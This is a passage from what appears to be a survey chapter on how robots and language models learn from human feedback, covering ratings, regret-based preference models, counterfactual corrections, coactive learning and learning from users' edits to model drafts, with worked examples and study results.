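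The third barrier applies most directly to comparative statements and reasons. One person knew what they wanted but said "I don't have the right adjectives", which are needed for requests such as "slower" or "less formal". Another said it was hard to explain why an answer was wrong, as giving a reason requires. Some of the less experienced users did not know they could give feedback.

Sharma and colleagues then built an interface to lower these barriers. Users could highlight part of an answer and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or have the system ask them questions about vague feedback. Twenty people wrote one text with this interface and another with ordinary ChatGPT. With the interface, 58% of feedback messages referred to the goal, compared with 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% said specifically what to change, compared with 66%. Messages were also more than twice as long.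 The share that was clearly worded was 85% with the interface and 78% with ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people. Nine of the 20 still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was on them.

These results suggest that pointing helps people say what should change, perhaps because they no longer have to describe where the problem is. Someone watching a video of a robot could point in a similar way by pausing it at the moment the robot passed the stove. The new interface ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so newer chatbots may lose track of the goal less often. Users would still have to find the right adjectives, although better models could suggest some.

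### From what people mention to what they want

The simulated teacher that Yang and colleagues built is more likely to comment on a feature when more reward is at stake. Research on undoing suggests that human teachers may not always mention what matters most to them, because an unusual fault comes to mind more easily than a familiar one.

A small calculation shows how this could mislead a learner. Suppose a robot arm always passes too close to the stove, and today it also moves jerkily, which it rarely does. Its owner cares three times as much about the stove as about the jerking. If importance alone decided which fault the owner mentioned, 75% of remarks after attempts like this one would be about the stove. Now suppose that the jerking comes to mind three times as easily because it is unusual, and that the chance of a remark is proportional to importance multiplied by ease:

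$$\text{stove} : \text{jerking} = (3 \times 1) : (1 \times 3) = 1 : 1$$

The owner now mentions each fault half the time. A learner that treats frequency as a measure of importance would conclude that the two faults matter equally, and more remarks of the same kind would only make it more certain.

People can also imagine changing one thing while blaming another. In 1996 David Mandel and Darrin Lehman found that readers of a crash story tended to imagine the victim choosing differently, such as taking another route, but to name the other driver as the cause. The readers' first answer was about how to prevent the crash, and the second was about what caused it. Someone who says "you should have gone round the table" may likewise be describing the easiest way to avoid a spill, without objecting to the direct route itself.

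Silence is just as hard to interpret. The owner may stop mentioning the stove after a month because the arm's route has come to seem normal, not because they have stopped worrying. Teachers also give up on feedback that has no effect. Many of the people who trained Sophie tried attaching rewards to objects, noticed that it made no difference, and did it less as training went on. A designer who looked only at the end of those sessions might conclude that people did not want to guide her.

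People's remarks are still worth learning from, because people tend to imagine changing things that someone could have controlled, and a robot can often change those things. A remark is therefore reasonable evidence that the speaker cares about something and of which way they want it to change, but weaker evidence of how much they care about it compared with things they didn't mention. To learn how much each matters, the robot could show the owner a smooth movement close to the stove and a jerky one farther away, and ask which they prefer.

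## What can be inferred from a rating, a choice and a sentence

To learn from feedback, a robot needs to estimate what the person compared its behaviour with. A rating doesn't include this information, so two people who want the same thing can give the same action opposite ratings.

### The comparison hidden in a rating

Suppose the arm can fetch the spoon by three routes. Its owner values crossing the stove at 2 points, following the edge of the counter at 6 and going round the table at 10. Today the arm follows the edge. This is 4 points worse than the best route and 4 points better than the arm's usual route across the stove. If the owner expected the arm to follow the edge, it is neither better nor worse than expected. The owner could therefore rate the same action −4, +4 or 0, depending on the comparison.

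Learning methods differ in what they assume a rating compares. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) divides them by whether they assume the rating depends on the agent's current policy, its rule for choosing actions. TAMER assumes it does not, and COACH assumes it does.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with a virtual dog. Online workers had to train it to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. The bad dog walked straight across the green squares, the alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and the good dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the long safe route.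 Workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

The first step of the third round was identical for everyone. Its average score was 9.8 when the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 when its behaviour had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. Only the 9.8 differed reliably from the other two. A learner that took these scores as the value of the step would have reached opposite conclusions about it depending on the dog's earlier behaviour.

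COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, interprets a rating as the advantage of an action:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its current policy π. *V* is the total it can expect if it follows π from the start. While the arm nearly always crosses the stove, *V* is about 2, so following the edge is rated +4. Once the arm nearly always goes round the table, *V* is about 10, so following the edge is rated −4. An owner who rates this way can praise an improvement and later stop praising it without contradicting themselves.

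COACH uses each rating to make the rated action more or less likely, and a rating of zero changes nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues compared it with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. With many quick rewards, they trained TAMER to keep the robot still in front of a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it then drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of what staying still was worth. Under COACH, any reward for staying still would have strengthened the behaviour.

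COACH learned all five behaviours in the study in under two minutes each, while TAMER failed on the two that combined simpler skills. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two would perform with ordinary users.

The dog experiment also fits COACH's interpretation less well than the change of sign suggests. When the dog had been alright before and was alright again, its advantage was zero because it had done no better or worse than usual, but workers gave it a clearly negative score. They may have been comparing it with the shortest route as well as with its past behaviour, or punishing it for failing to improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH settles on a stable policy if every rating equals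 the advantage, but the advantage depends on the agent's policy, which a person can only estimate by watching the agent.

### Choices that measure distance from the best

Pairwise choices can hide a reference point as well, especially when people compare short clips of behaviour. The usual model assumes that people tend to pick the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best available behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip σ is

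$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^{*}(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^{*}(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

*V\** is the most reward the agent could still collect from a state, and the sum is the reward it collects during the clip. The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference in regret instead of reward, and gives the clip with less regret a higher probability of being preferred.

Suppose the arm loses 1 point for every step and starts five steps from the spoon. In one clip it takes two steps towards the spoon, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip leaves the arm three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second leaves it seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

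The two models can also favour opposite clips. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of driving. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it contains no penalty, but most people would surely say that the second shows better driving.

Judging by regret also distinguishes a good decision from a lucky one. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action worth 0 points and a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and otherwise wins 11. The gamble is better because it gains 0.5 points on average. If the prize were 9, it would lose 0.5 points on average and the safe action would be better. Someone who always picks the clip with the higher total ranks a win first, the safe action second and a loss last with either prize, so a learner could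 never tell from these choices whether to gamble. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices made according to regret always contain enough information to recover the best policies, while choices made according to total reward may not. For example, adding 2 points to every step turns a penalty of 1 into a bonus of 1, so the arm should now avoid the spoon to keep collecting the bonus. Choices between two equally long clips stay the same, though, because the addition raises both totals by the same amount.

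Both models give a choice the same meaning when it is between complete attempts that start in the same state and the task has predictable results. This is true of the choice between the two spoon trajectories, A and B. The models give different meanings when people see fragments of attempts, which is common because fragments are quicker to judge.

The regret model assumes more about the person, who has to be able to recognise good behaviour. A novice watching a robot perform surgery probably couldn't. But in a grid game where a vehicle makes deliveries, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted online workers' choices better than total reward did, and that policies learned with it were better. If people do judge by regret, a learner that assumes they judge by total reward will systematically mistake how far an action falls short of the best one for the reward itself, as *Learning Optimal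 Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes.

### Training people to fit the model

If people and the model disagree, a designer can change the model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025, revised April 2026) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a version of the delivery game. They first taught everyone the game's rewards so they could check each answer against both models. The table compares each group they tried to influence with a group they did not.

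| What the researchers did | People per group | Did choices move towards total reward? | Did choices move towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the total reward or regret of each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate one of them | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | Not reliably |

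Displaying the numbers only works when the designer already knows the reward function, which would make people's choices unnecessary. Training people and rewording the question are practical. Compared with the plain question "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people's choices slightly towards total reward. Asking which "reflects better decision-making" had no reliable effect on how well regret predicted their answers.

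People trained to calculate regret did not carry it over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because these people reported more difficulty focusing than those trained on total reward. The people trained on regret may also have had little room to improve. In the new game, regret predicted the choices of untrained people better than total reward predicted the choices of people trained to use it. This supports the claim that regret is closer than total reward to how people judge without instruction, at least in games whose rewards they have just learned.

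Choices that fit a model better don't always produce a better reward function. After training in the original game, people followed total reward more closely, yet the reward functions learned from their choices did worse than those learned from the untrained group's choices. The researchers attribute this to the total-reward model's inability to detect a constant added to the reward. A question's wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but it reliably moved them towards judging the quality of the decision.

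A designer might want answers based on total reward as well as answers based on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that total reward ranks winning a lottery above losing it, while regret identifies buying the ticket as a mistake.

### Regret in language-model training

Training a language model on people's choices usually treats a whole answer as one action, which largely removes the difference between total reward and regret. The difference returns when a model reasons in several steps. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) present a method for this case, RePO, in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that someone who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares it with what the writer could have done instead.

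RePO defines the regret of a step as the best result achievable from that point, minus the result to expect if the writer takes the step and then continues in their own way. Knox and colleagues assumed that the agent acts as well as possible after the clip. RePO drops this assumption, because the model that wrote the solution may go on to make mistakes. Kim, Cho and colleagues show that the regret of a step *o* equals

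$$\alpha\left(D - \log\frac{\pi^{*}(o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}\right)$$

The fraction compares the step's probability under the best policy with its probability under the original model. *D* measures how far the writer's later steps depart from the best policy, and α is a constant that sets the scale. A step has low regret if it is much more likely under the best policy than under the original model and the writer then continues much as the best policy would. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, uses only the fraction.

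A Qwen3-4B model trained with RePO beat one trained with DPO on four of five mathematics tests. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, it scored 90.6% to DPO's 87.9%. But KTO, a method that learns from good/bad labels and does not use regret, beat RePO on all five tests. KTO scored 90.8% on GSM8K and 67.4% on the harder MATH test, where RePO scored 65.5%. On tests of general helpfulness judged by other language models, each method won some comparisons.

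In another experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the ends off correct solutions and added training pairs that marked the shortened versions as worse. With 30,000 extra pairs, DPO's GSM8K score on a smaller model rose from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's stayed near 80%. They conclude that RePO already treats unfinished solutions as worse and doesn't need the extra pairs. However, in the paper's main comparison, DPO scored 77.3% on the same test without the extra pairs, so most of the gain may be due to a weak baseline.

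None of this shows that people judge by regret. Language models wrote the answers in the training data, and the preferred solution in each mathematics pair was the correct one. Kim and colleagues cite Kahneman and Miller's norm theory to support their approach, but that theory is about comparisons with similar occasions, not with the best possible behaviour.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

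Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single way of describing all these kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the person picks an option more often the better it is. To use the idea, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done or said, and which robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability that the person picks option *c* from the set *C* is

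$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The function ψ links each option to a behaviour, and *r* is the person's reward for that behaviour. If an option stands for several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero they choose at random, and at high values they almost always pick the best one. With two behaviours and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

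| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "Good" or "bad" | "Good" stands for what the robot did, "bad" for what the person expected it to do |
| Pairwise choice | A or B | The trajectory itself |
| Comparative statement | "Faster", "slower", "farther", "closer" and so on | Trajectories that differ from the attempt in that direction |
| Counterfactual statement | The fact or the foil | What the robot did, or the named alternative |

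The entry for ratings shows that a rating implicitly compares a trajectory with what the person expected. The person's reward for spoon trajectory A was 1.2. If they expected something as good as B, with a reward of 1.7, they call A good with probability 0.38. If they expected a clumsier attempt worth 0.7, the probability is 0.62. A robot that misjudges their expectations will therefore misinterpret the rating.

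Jeon and colleagues give the instruction "Avoid the rug" as an example of language feedback, and it stands for every path that stays off the rug. Comparative statements fit the same scheme if the designer decides how large a change each one stands for. Suppose that after A, each statement stands for a change of 0.2 in one feature. With the earlier weights of 2 for distance and 1 for speed, "farther" leads to a reward of 1.6, "faster" to 1.4, "slower" to 1.0 and "closer" to 0.8. A fairly reliable speaker with β = 10 says "farther" 88% of the time and "faster" 12%. With β = 1, the figures are 36% and 29%, so the agent can infer much less from the remark.

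Considering what else a person could have said can prevent an overly literal interpretation. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The formula accounts for this because the set of options also includes "Stay where you are". An action has a set of options even if nobody intended it as feedback. For example, a person who switches a robot off chooses to have it stop where it is over letting it continue.

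What we can infer from a counterfactual statement depends heavily on how many options the speaker considered. If the speaker compared only two routes, "you should have gone round the table" means that this route is better than the one the robot took. If they considered every route the arm could take, it means that going round the table is probably among the best. When a user supplies an improved trajectory, Jeon and colleagues cautiously compare it only with the original. They also acknowledge that, more generally, nobody observes an implicit set of options, so a designer who guesses it wrongly may infer a worse reward function.

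### Speakers who pick the most useful sentence

A helpful speaker also considers what the listener will do with a sentence. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models this with a guide who advises tourists on picking mushrooms, whose value depends on their colour and pattern. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2". As in the shape-collecting game, descriptions carry over to new situations better than instructions do.

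In the model, the guide more often picks sentences that bring the tourist more reward. If the tourist will visit *H* patches, a sentence is worth

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{later}}$$

*U*<sub>now</sub> is the reward the sentence brings in the present patch, and *U*<sub>later</sub> is the average reward it brings in future ones. Only *U*<sub>now</sub> counts when there is one patch, but *U*<sub>later</sub> makes up three quarters of the value when there are four. The listener infers the reward function from the sentence by estimating, for each possible function, how likely a guide with that function would be to say it.

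A person watching every move of a robot arm might say "go round the table", while someone about to leave the arm alone for the day has more reason to say "keep away from anything hot". The robot should be slower to generalise from the first instruction, because the speaker may have been thinking only of the current attempt.

To test the model, the researchers collected 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 people, who chose their sentences from menus. People mostly gave instructions when a tourist would visit a single patch and mostly gave descriptions when more patches followed. The table shows the average reward per future patch for listeners that made different assumptions about the guide. The highest possible average was 1.75.

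| How the listener interprets the advice | Reward per future patch |
|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes the guide thinks only of the present patch | 0.83 |
| Assumes the guide plans for four patches | 0.91 |
| Knows how many patches the tourist will visit | 0.93 |
| Infers from the advice how far ahead the guide is thinking | 0.94 |

The last listener did slightly better than the one that knew the true number, because people did not follow the theory exactly. Sumers and colleagues then let each listener keep learning by trial and error. Over 25 choices, a learner without advice scored 12.1 points less than it would have by always picking the best mushroom. With advice, the gap was 10.2 points for the literal listener and 9.6 for the one that inferred the guide's planning.

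People were also more honest than the model predicted. A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward will sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1, because this makes the tourist more likely to choose spotted mushrooms. The participants often gave the true value even when a false one would have brought more reward. A listener that expected honesty could therefore learn more from each description. The menus limit how far these results apply to ordinary speech, since people could not make up their own sentences and the listener knew every option.

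### A worked comparison in bits

With a set of options for each kind of feedback, we can compare how much each one teaches. Suppose a user cares about exactly one of three features of the arm's movement: speed, distance from the stove or height. They want it fast, far from the stove and low. The robot starts by treating the three features as equally likely to be the one that matters. Its uncertainty, in bits, is

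$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability it gives to feature *i*. At the start, this comes to log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.58 bits. The information gained from feedback is the amount by which this number falls.

The robot arm's first attempt is slow, close to the stove and too high. The table shows what the robot should infer from different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Distance | Height | Speed | Gain in bits |
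|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Chooses a slow, distant path over a fast, close one | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| "Farther from the stove", if 90% of remarks name what matters | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| The same remark, if half of all remarks name the stove regardless | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| The same remark, if users don't know the height can change | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

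The rating gives no information about what the user cares about, because every possible user would have called the attempt bad. When choosing between the two paths, a user who cares about distance picks the distant path 90% of the time, one who cares about speed picks it 10% of the time, and one who cares about height picks it 50% of the time because the paths have the same height. Dividing each of these probabilities by their sum, 1.5, gives the second row. When giving a sentence, the user names the feature they care about 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time.

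The example understates how much information a rating can provide. If the first attempt had been fast but still close and high, only a user who cared about speed would have been likely to call it good. At the same 90% reliability, a rating would then provide 0.48 bits on average, more than the choice in the table. A choice between a better pair of paths would also provide 0.48 bits, the most that any question with two answers can provide here. The sentence provides more because the user picks it from three possibilities.

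Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot could calculate expected gains like these to decide which kind of feedback to request, after subtracting a penalty for demands such as the person's time. In their experiments, demonstrations were most useful at the beginning and pairwise choices became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

The sentence loses most of its advantage if people mention whatever is most noticeable. Suppose half of all remarks are about the stove because it is glowing red, and the other half follow the 90% rule. A user who cares about distance then says "farther from the stove" 95% of the time, but other users also say it 52.5% of the time, so the gain from hearing it is only 0.06 bits. Remarks about speed or height are still informative because the user has passed over the obvious complaint. They raise the average gain to 0.38 bits. If every remark were about the stove, the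 gain would be zero.

A robot that doesn't account for this habit will be overconfident. After one remark about the stove, it gives distance a probability of 90% when the evidence supports 48%. After a second, independent remark, it gives distance 99% when the evidence supports 62%.

Misjudging which options users consider has a similar effect. Suppose users think the arm's height is fixed, so when the robot asks for a comment, they say only "faster" or "farther from the stove". Those who care about height pick one at random, while the others name the feature they care about 90% of the time. The sentence then has the same probabilities as the pairwise choice and provides the same 0.35 bits of information. A robot that assumes three options still assigns 90% probability to distance when it hears "farther from the stove", and almost rules out height. A menu of sentences would prevent this mistake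 by showing users that they could ask for a lower path, but they could no longer mention a problem that the designer had not thought of.

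## Learning from a named alternative: "you should have done that instead"

When a person says "you should have gone round the table", the robot can learn from two trajectories although it performed only one. It has a recording of the fact, and it can plan a route round the table to serve as the foil. The pair works like a pairwise choice in which the person picked the foil. In an ordinary pairwise choice the program selects both options, but here the person supplies one, which may be an option the program would never have offered. The person can only suggest what they think of, so the foil may be better than the fact and still far from the best route available.

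### Coactive learning

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) presents a method for learning from this kind of feedback. In each round, the system proposes something and the user responds with something they like better, without giving a score. For example, a service recommends film A, but the user browses the catalogue and rents film B. This shows that they preferred B to A, though they may have overlooked a film they would have liked even more.

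The simplest version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and it proposes whatever scores highest under its current weights. When the user returns an alternative, the program adds the foil's features to the weights and subtracts the fact's:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \phi(\text{foil}) - \phi(\text{fact})$$

Here *w* is the list of weights and φ is the list of features. A feature's weight increases if the foil has more of it than the fact, decreases if the foil has less, and stays the same if they have equal amounts.

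Suppose the robot arm starts with weight 0 on distance from the stove and weight 1 on speed. Trajectory A has features (0.2, 0.8) and trajectory B has (0.6, 0.5), so the arm picks A. Its owner says it should have taken B. Each such correction adds (0.4, −0.3) to the weights.

| Corrections so far | Weights (distance, speed) | Score of A | Score of B | The arm picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
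| 1 | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.64 | 0.59 | A |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.48 | 0.68 | B |

The owner has to correct the arm twice, because the first correction reduces A's lead over B without removing it. After the second, the weights have the same 2:1 ratio as the owner's true weights, so the arm would rank any two trajectories as the owner does. The matching ratio is luck, because the rule only moves the weights until the owner stops objecting, and many other weights would also make the arm pick B.

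### How fast the proposals improve

Shivaswamy and Joachims measure progress by average regret, which is how far the system's proposals fall short of the best available option, averaged over *T* rounds. How fast regret falls depends on the quality of the foils, which they describe by α, the fraction of the possible improvement a foil achieves. If the best trajectory is worth 2.2 to the owner and A is worth 1.2, the possible improvement is 1.0. B is worth 1.7, so it achieves half of that improvement and α is 0.5.

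People will sometimes do worse than that. The amount by which a foil misses the standard set by α is called its slack, ξ. If the owner mistakenly recommends a route worth 1.0, the reward falls by 0.2 when it should have risen by at least 0.5, so ξ is 0.7. With these terms, the guarantee is

$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2L\,\lVert w^{*}\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

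*L* is the greatest length a feature list can have, treated as a vector, and ‖*w\**‖ is the length of the person's true weight vector. The program does not need the values of α or ξ, which appear only in the analysis.

The proof compares the learned weights' progress towards the true weights with the length of the learned weight vector. Each time the user returns a real improvement, the learned weights move towards the true ones by an amount equal to the reward gained. But the vector can't grow quickly. The system proposes whatever its current weights score highest, so the update never points in the direction those weights already favour. After *T* rounds, the vector is at most 2*L*√*T* long. This limits the total improvement that users can have supplied, so the average regret is at most proportional to 1/√*T*. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can beat this rate in general.

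For the spoon task, *L* is about 1.41 because neither feature exceeds 1, and the weights (2, 1) have a length of about 2.24. With α at 0.5 and no slack, the bound on average regret is 1.26 after 100 rounds and 0.13 after 10,000. Rewards in this task range only from 0 to 3, so the guarantee says nothing at all about the first 17 rounds. (It also assumes that all weights start at zero, which they did not in the example above.)

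In practice, learning can be much faster. Shivaswamy and Joachims used a large set of film ratings to simulate users and found that regret fell substantially after tens of recommendations, even with a moderate α. In a simulated search task, foils with an α of 1 worked better than foils with an α of at least 0.1, but by much less than a factor of ten.

Errors matter more in the long run. If the average slack stays at 0.1 and α is 0.5, the first term of the bound stays at 0.2 no matter how long the person keeps teaching. When no weighted sum could exactly fit the simulated users' preferences, regret levelled off above zero.

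Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked whether people supply improvements, using recordings of 16 students who had answered questions with Google. They built a foil for each list of results by moving everything the student clicked to the top. Five judges ranked the results separately. By their rankings, the new list was better about 60% of the time, worse about 10% and equally good about 30%, usually because it was identical to the original. The foils were still accurate when students got the results in reverse order without knowing it. The students were working for themselves and didn't know they were teaching, so the study can't show how well people name alternatives on purpose.

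The same mathematics applies to robots. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) proves the corresponding bound for learning from people who improve a robot's trajectory, and *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the update as a special case of a more general method for learning from corrections.

### Adding the foil to TAMER

Karalus and Lindner instead extend TAMER, which learns to predict a person's ratings. An ordinary rating gives TAMER one training example. If the arm cuts across the stove and the owner rates this −1, TAMER learns that cutting across is bad there, but not what to do instead. It may have to try several other actions before finding one the owner likes.

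In the extended version, the person can follow a negative rating with a counterfactual action ("you should have gone round") or a counterfactual state ("putting the plate down would have been fine on a clear counter"). Unlike in coactive learning, the program gives this alternative, the foil, its own score, the opposite of the fact's. It then uses the foil as a second training example, making an extra update to the neural network that predicts the scores.

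The loss for this update has three parts. Two measure the errors in the predicted scores for the fact and the foil. The third uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and equals 1 when they point the same way. The spoon trajectories' feature lists, for instance, have a cosine similarity of 0.81, even though the owner clearly prefers one of the trajectories. A fact and its foil usually have a lot in common, since only the action or the state differs, and a network tends to give similar inputs similar scores. The cosine term penalises the network for treating the two alike.

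Karalus and Lindner tested the method on three standard tasks: CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; LunarLander, where it lands a spacecraft; and MiniGrid, a set of small mazes and rooms made of squares. They ran each test with 25 random seeds to reduce the effect of chance, and varied how often the teacher gave feedback and how good it was.

Counterfactual actions sped up learning more than counterfactual states. This makes sense because telling the agent when an action would have been right doesn't tell it what to do in the situation it was in. Upward counterfactuals also worked better than downward ones, and both worked better than random extra examples. The comparison with random examples matters because every counterfactual gives the network extra training, which might have helped by itself.

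However, CartPole is a weak test of whether naming an alternative helps. The agent can only push the cart left or right, so when a teacher calls one push bad, a program could guess that the other was better without being told. The lander has four actions, and a household robot has many more.

The teacher in all of these experiments was a program rather than a human, so it could produce foils instantly and without fatigue. *On the Challenges and Practices of RL from Real Human Feedback* describes a general gap between tests with synthetic feedback and real applications, which often have no known reward function from which a program could generate feedback.

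Karalus and Lindner presented the work at a conference in 2022, but nobody seems to have published a test of the method with human teachers since then. The closest evidence is Kircher's 2019 master's thesis, *Learning from Human Feedback*, which compared several ways for people to help a learning agent. In most of the experiments with real users, suggesting actions worked better than rating them. This supports the idea that people can usefully name actions, but it doesn't test whether a rating and a foil together work better than a suggestion alone.

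### Edits to a language model's answers

When someone edits a language model's draft, such as an email, the draft is the fact and the edited text is the foil. The edited text is a complete alternative, whereas a robot that hears "round the table" must work out the rest of the route. People edit for their own purposes, such as sending the email, so the feedback takes no extra effort. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) apply coactive learning to such edits in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. They point out that the edited text is usually not ideal, and that their method only needs it to be better than the draft.

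An edit shows exactly what the user changed, but not why. Suppose someone turns a paragraph into three bullet points. They may like bullet points everywhere, or only in notes to themselves, or they may simply have wanted something shorter. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had a language model guess the reason and write it down. Their method, CIPHER, works as follows:

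1. Find the five past documents most similar to the new one, and combine the preferences recorded for them into one description.
2. Add the description to the prompt and write a draft.
3. If the user edits the draft substantially, ask the language model what preference would explain the changes, and store the answer with the document.
4. If the user changes little or nothing, store the description that produced the draft.

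The last step matters because a language model given an unchanged draft would infer that the user has no preferences, when the draft already satisfied them. The system stores preferences as text, so the user can also read and correct them.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds each of summarizing documents and writing emails. GPT-4 simulated the user, whose hidden preferences varied with the kind of document, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer style for film reviews. They measured editing by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user inserted, deleted or replaced. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, the best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An assistant that was given the hidden preferences reduced it by 86% and 94%.

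Context made a large difference. Two simpler methods that inferred a single preference from edits to all kinds of document increased the amount of editing on summaries by 20% and 35%. Storytelling may suit a news article rewritten for children, but it would spoil notes on a Wikipedia page.

People took part only at the end, when three of them edited 20 drafts. They made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's drafts as to those of the assistant that knew the preferences. But the researchers had told them which preferences to apply, so this tested the finished drafts, not whether CIPHER can discover what real people like.

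### When the draft influences the edit

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, found several problems with learning from edits in Gao and colleagues' tests. The simulated user edited a draft only if it seemed unsatisfactory, so the system could not distinguish a draft that met 65% of the preferences from one that met all of them. The draft also influenced the final text, because people tend to keep much of the text they edit. The amount of editing was an unreliable measure, since it varied a lot even between drafts written from the same preferences.

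They therefore had the user and the assistant complete each task separately, so that the assistant's draft could not influence the user's text. Their method, PROSE, compares the two texts, revises its description of the user's preferences, writes a new version and compares again. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", checks each part against the user's earlier writing, and drops any that this writing does not support. This helps remove guesses based on a single unusual document.

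PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER on the new tests, in which GPT-4o played the user. Showing the language model examples of the user's writing also worked well, and combining this with PROSE improved on it by up to 9%. However, a real user would have to supply whole texts of their own, and many people use a writing assistant to avoid writing them. Someone's old emails might work instead, if they wrote them without help.

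Chat logs also contain plenty of feedback, but people usually describe the response they wanted without writing it out. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared training a model only on whether this feedback was positive or negative with training that also used its content. Adding the content helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

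### Training a model on edits

CIPHER and PROSE leave the language model unchanged. A company with thousands of edits can also retrain the model, but it must then decide how to interpret each edit. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three interpretations. The edited text can be treated as an example to imitate or as the better version in a pair with the draft, or the amount of editing can be used to measure how bad the draft was.

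Coactive learning uses the second interpretation. Misra and colleagues show that it leads to the Bradley–Terry model under a particular assumption about users. They assume that if one text is, say, three times as likely as another under the best policy for a user, that user is three times as likely to edit the worse text into the better one as the reverse. The probability that the edited text is preferred is then a logistic function of how much less editing it would need. This justifies training on edits with DPO, the common method for pairs of better and worse answers, even though a person wrote one of the answers.

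Imitation is riskier when users make only small improvements, because it treats a slightly better text as the goal. In coactive learning's terms, imitation assumes α is 1. To test this, Misra and colleagues simulated a thorough editor, who applied every hidden preference, and a light editor, who applied only some each time. They trained a small Llama model on the edits, then measured how much a thorough editor changed its new drafts. The table shows changes per word of the draft, so lower is better.

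| How the model learned from the edits | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, light editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, light editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
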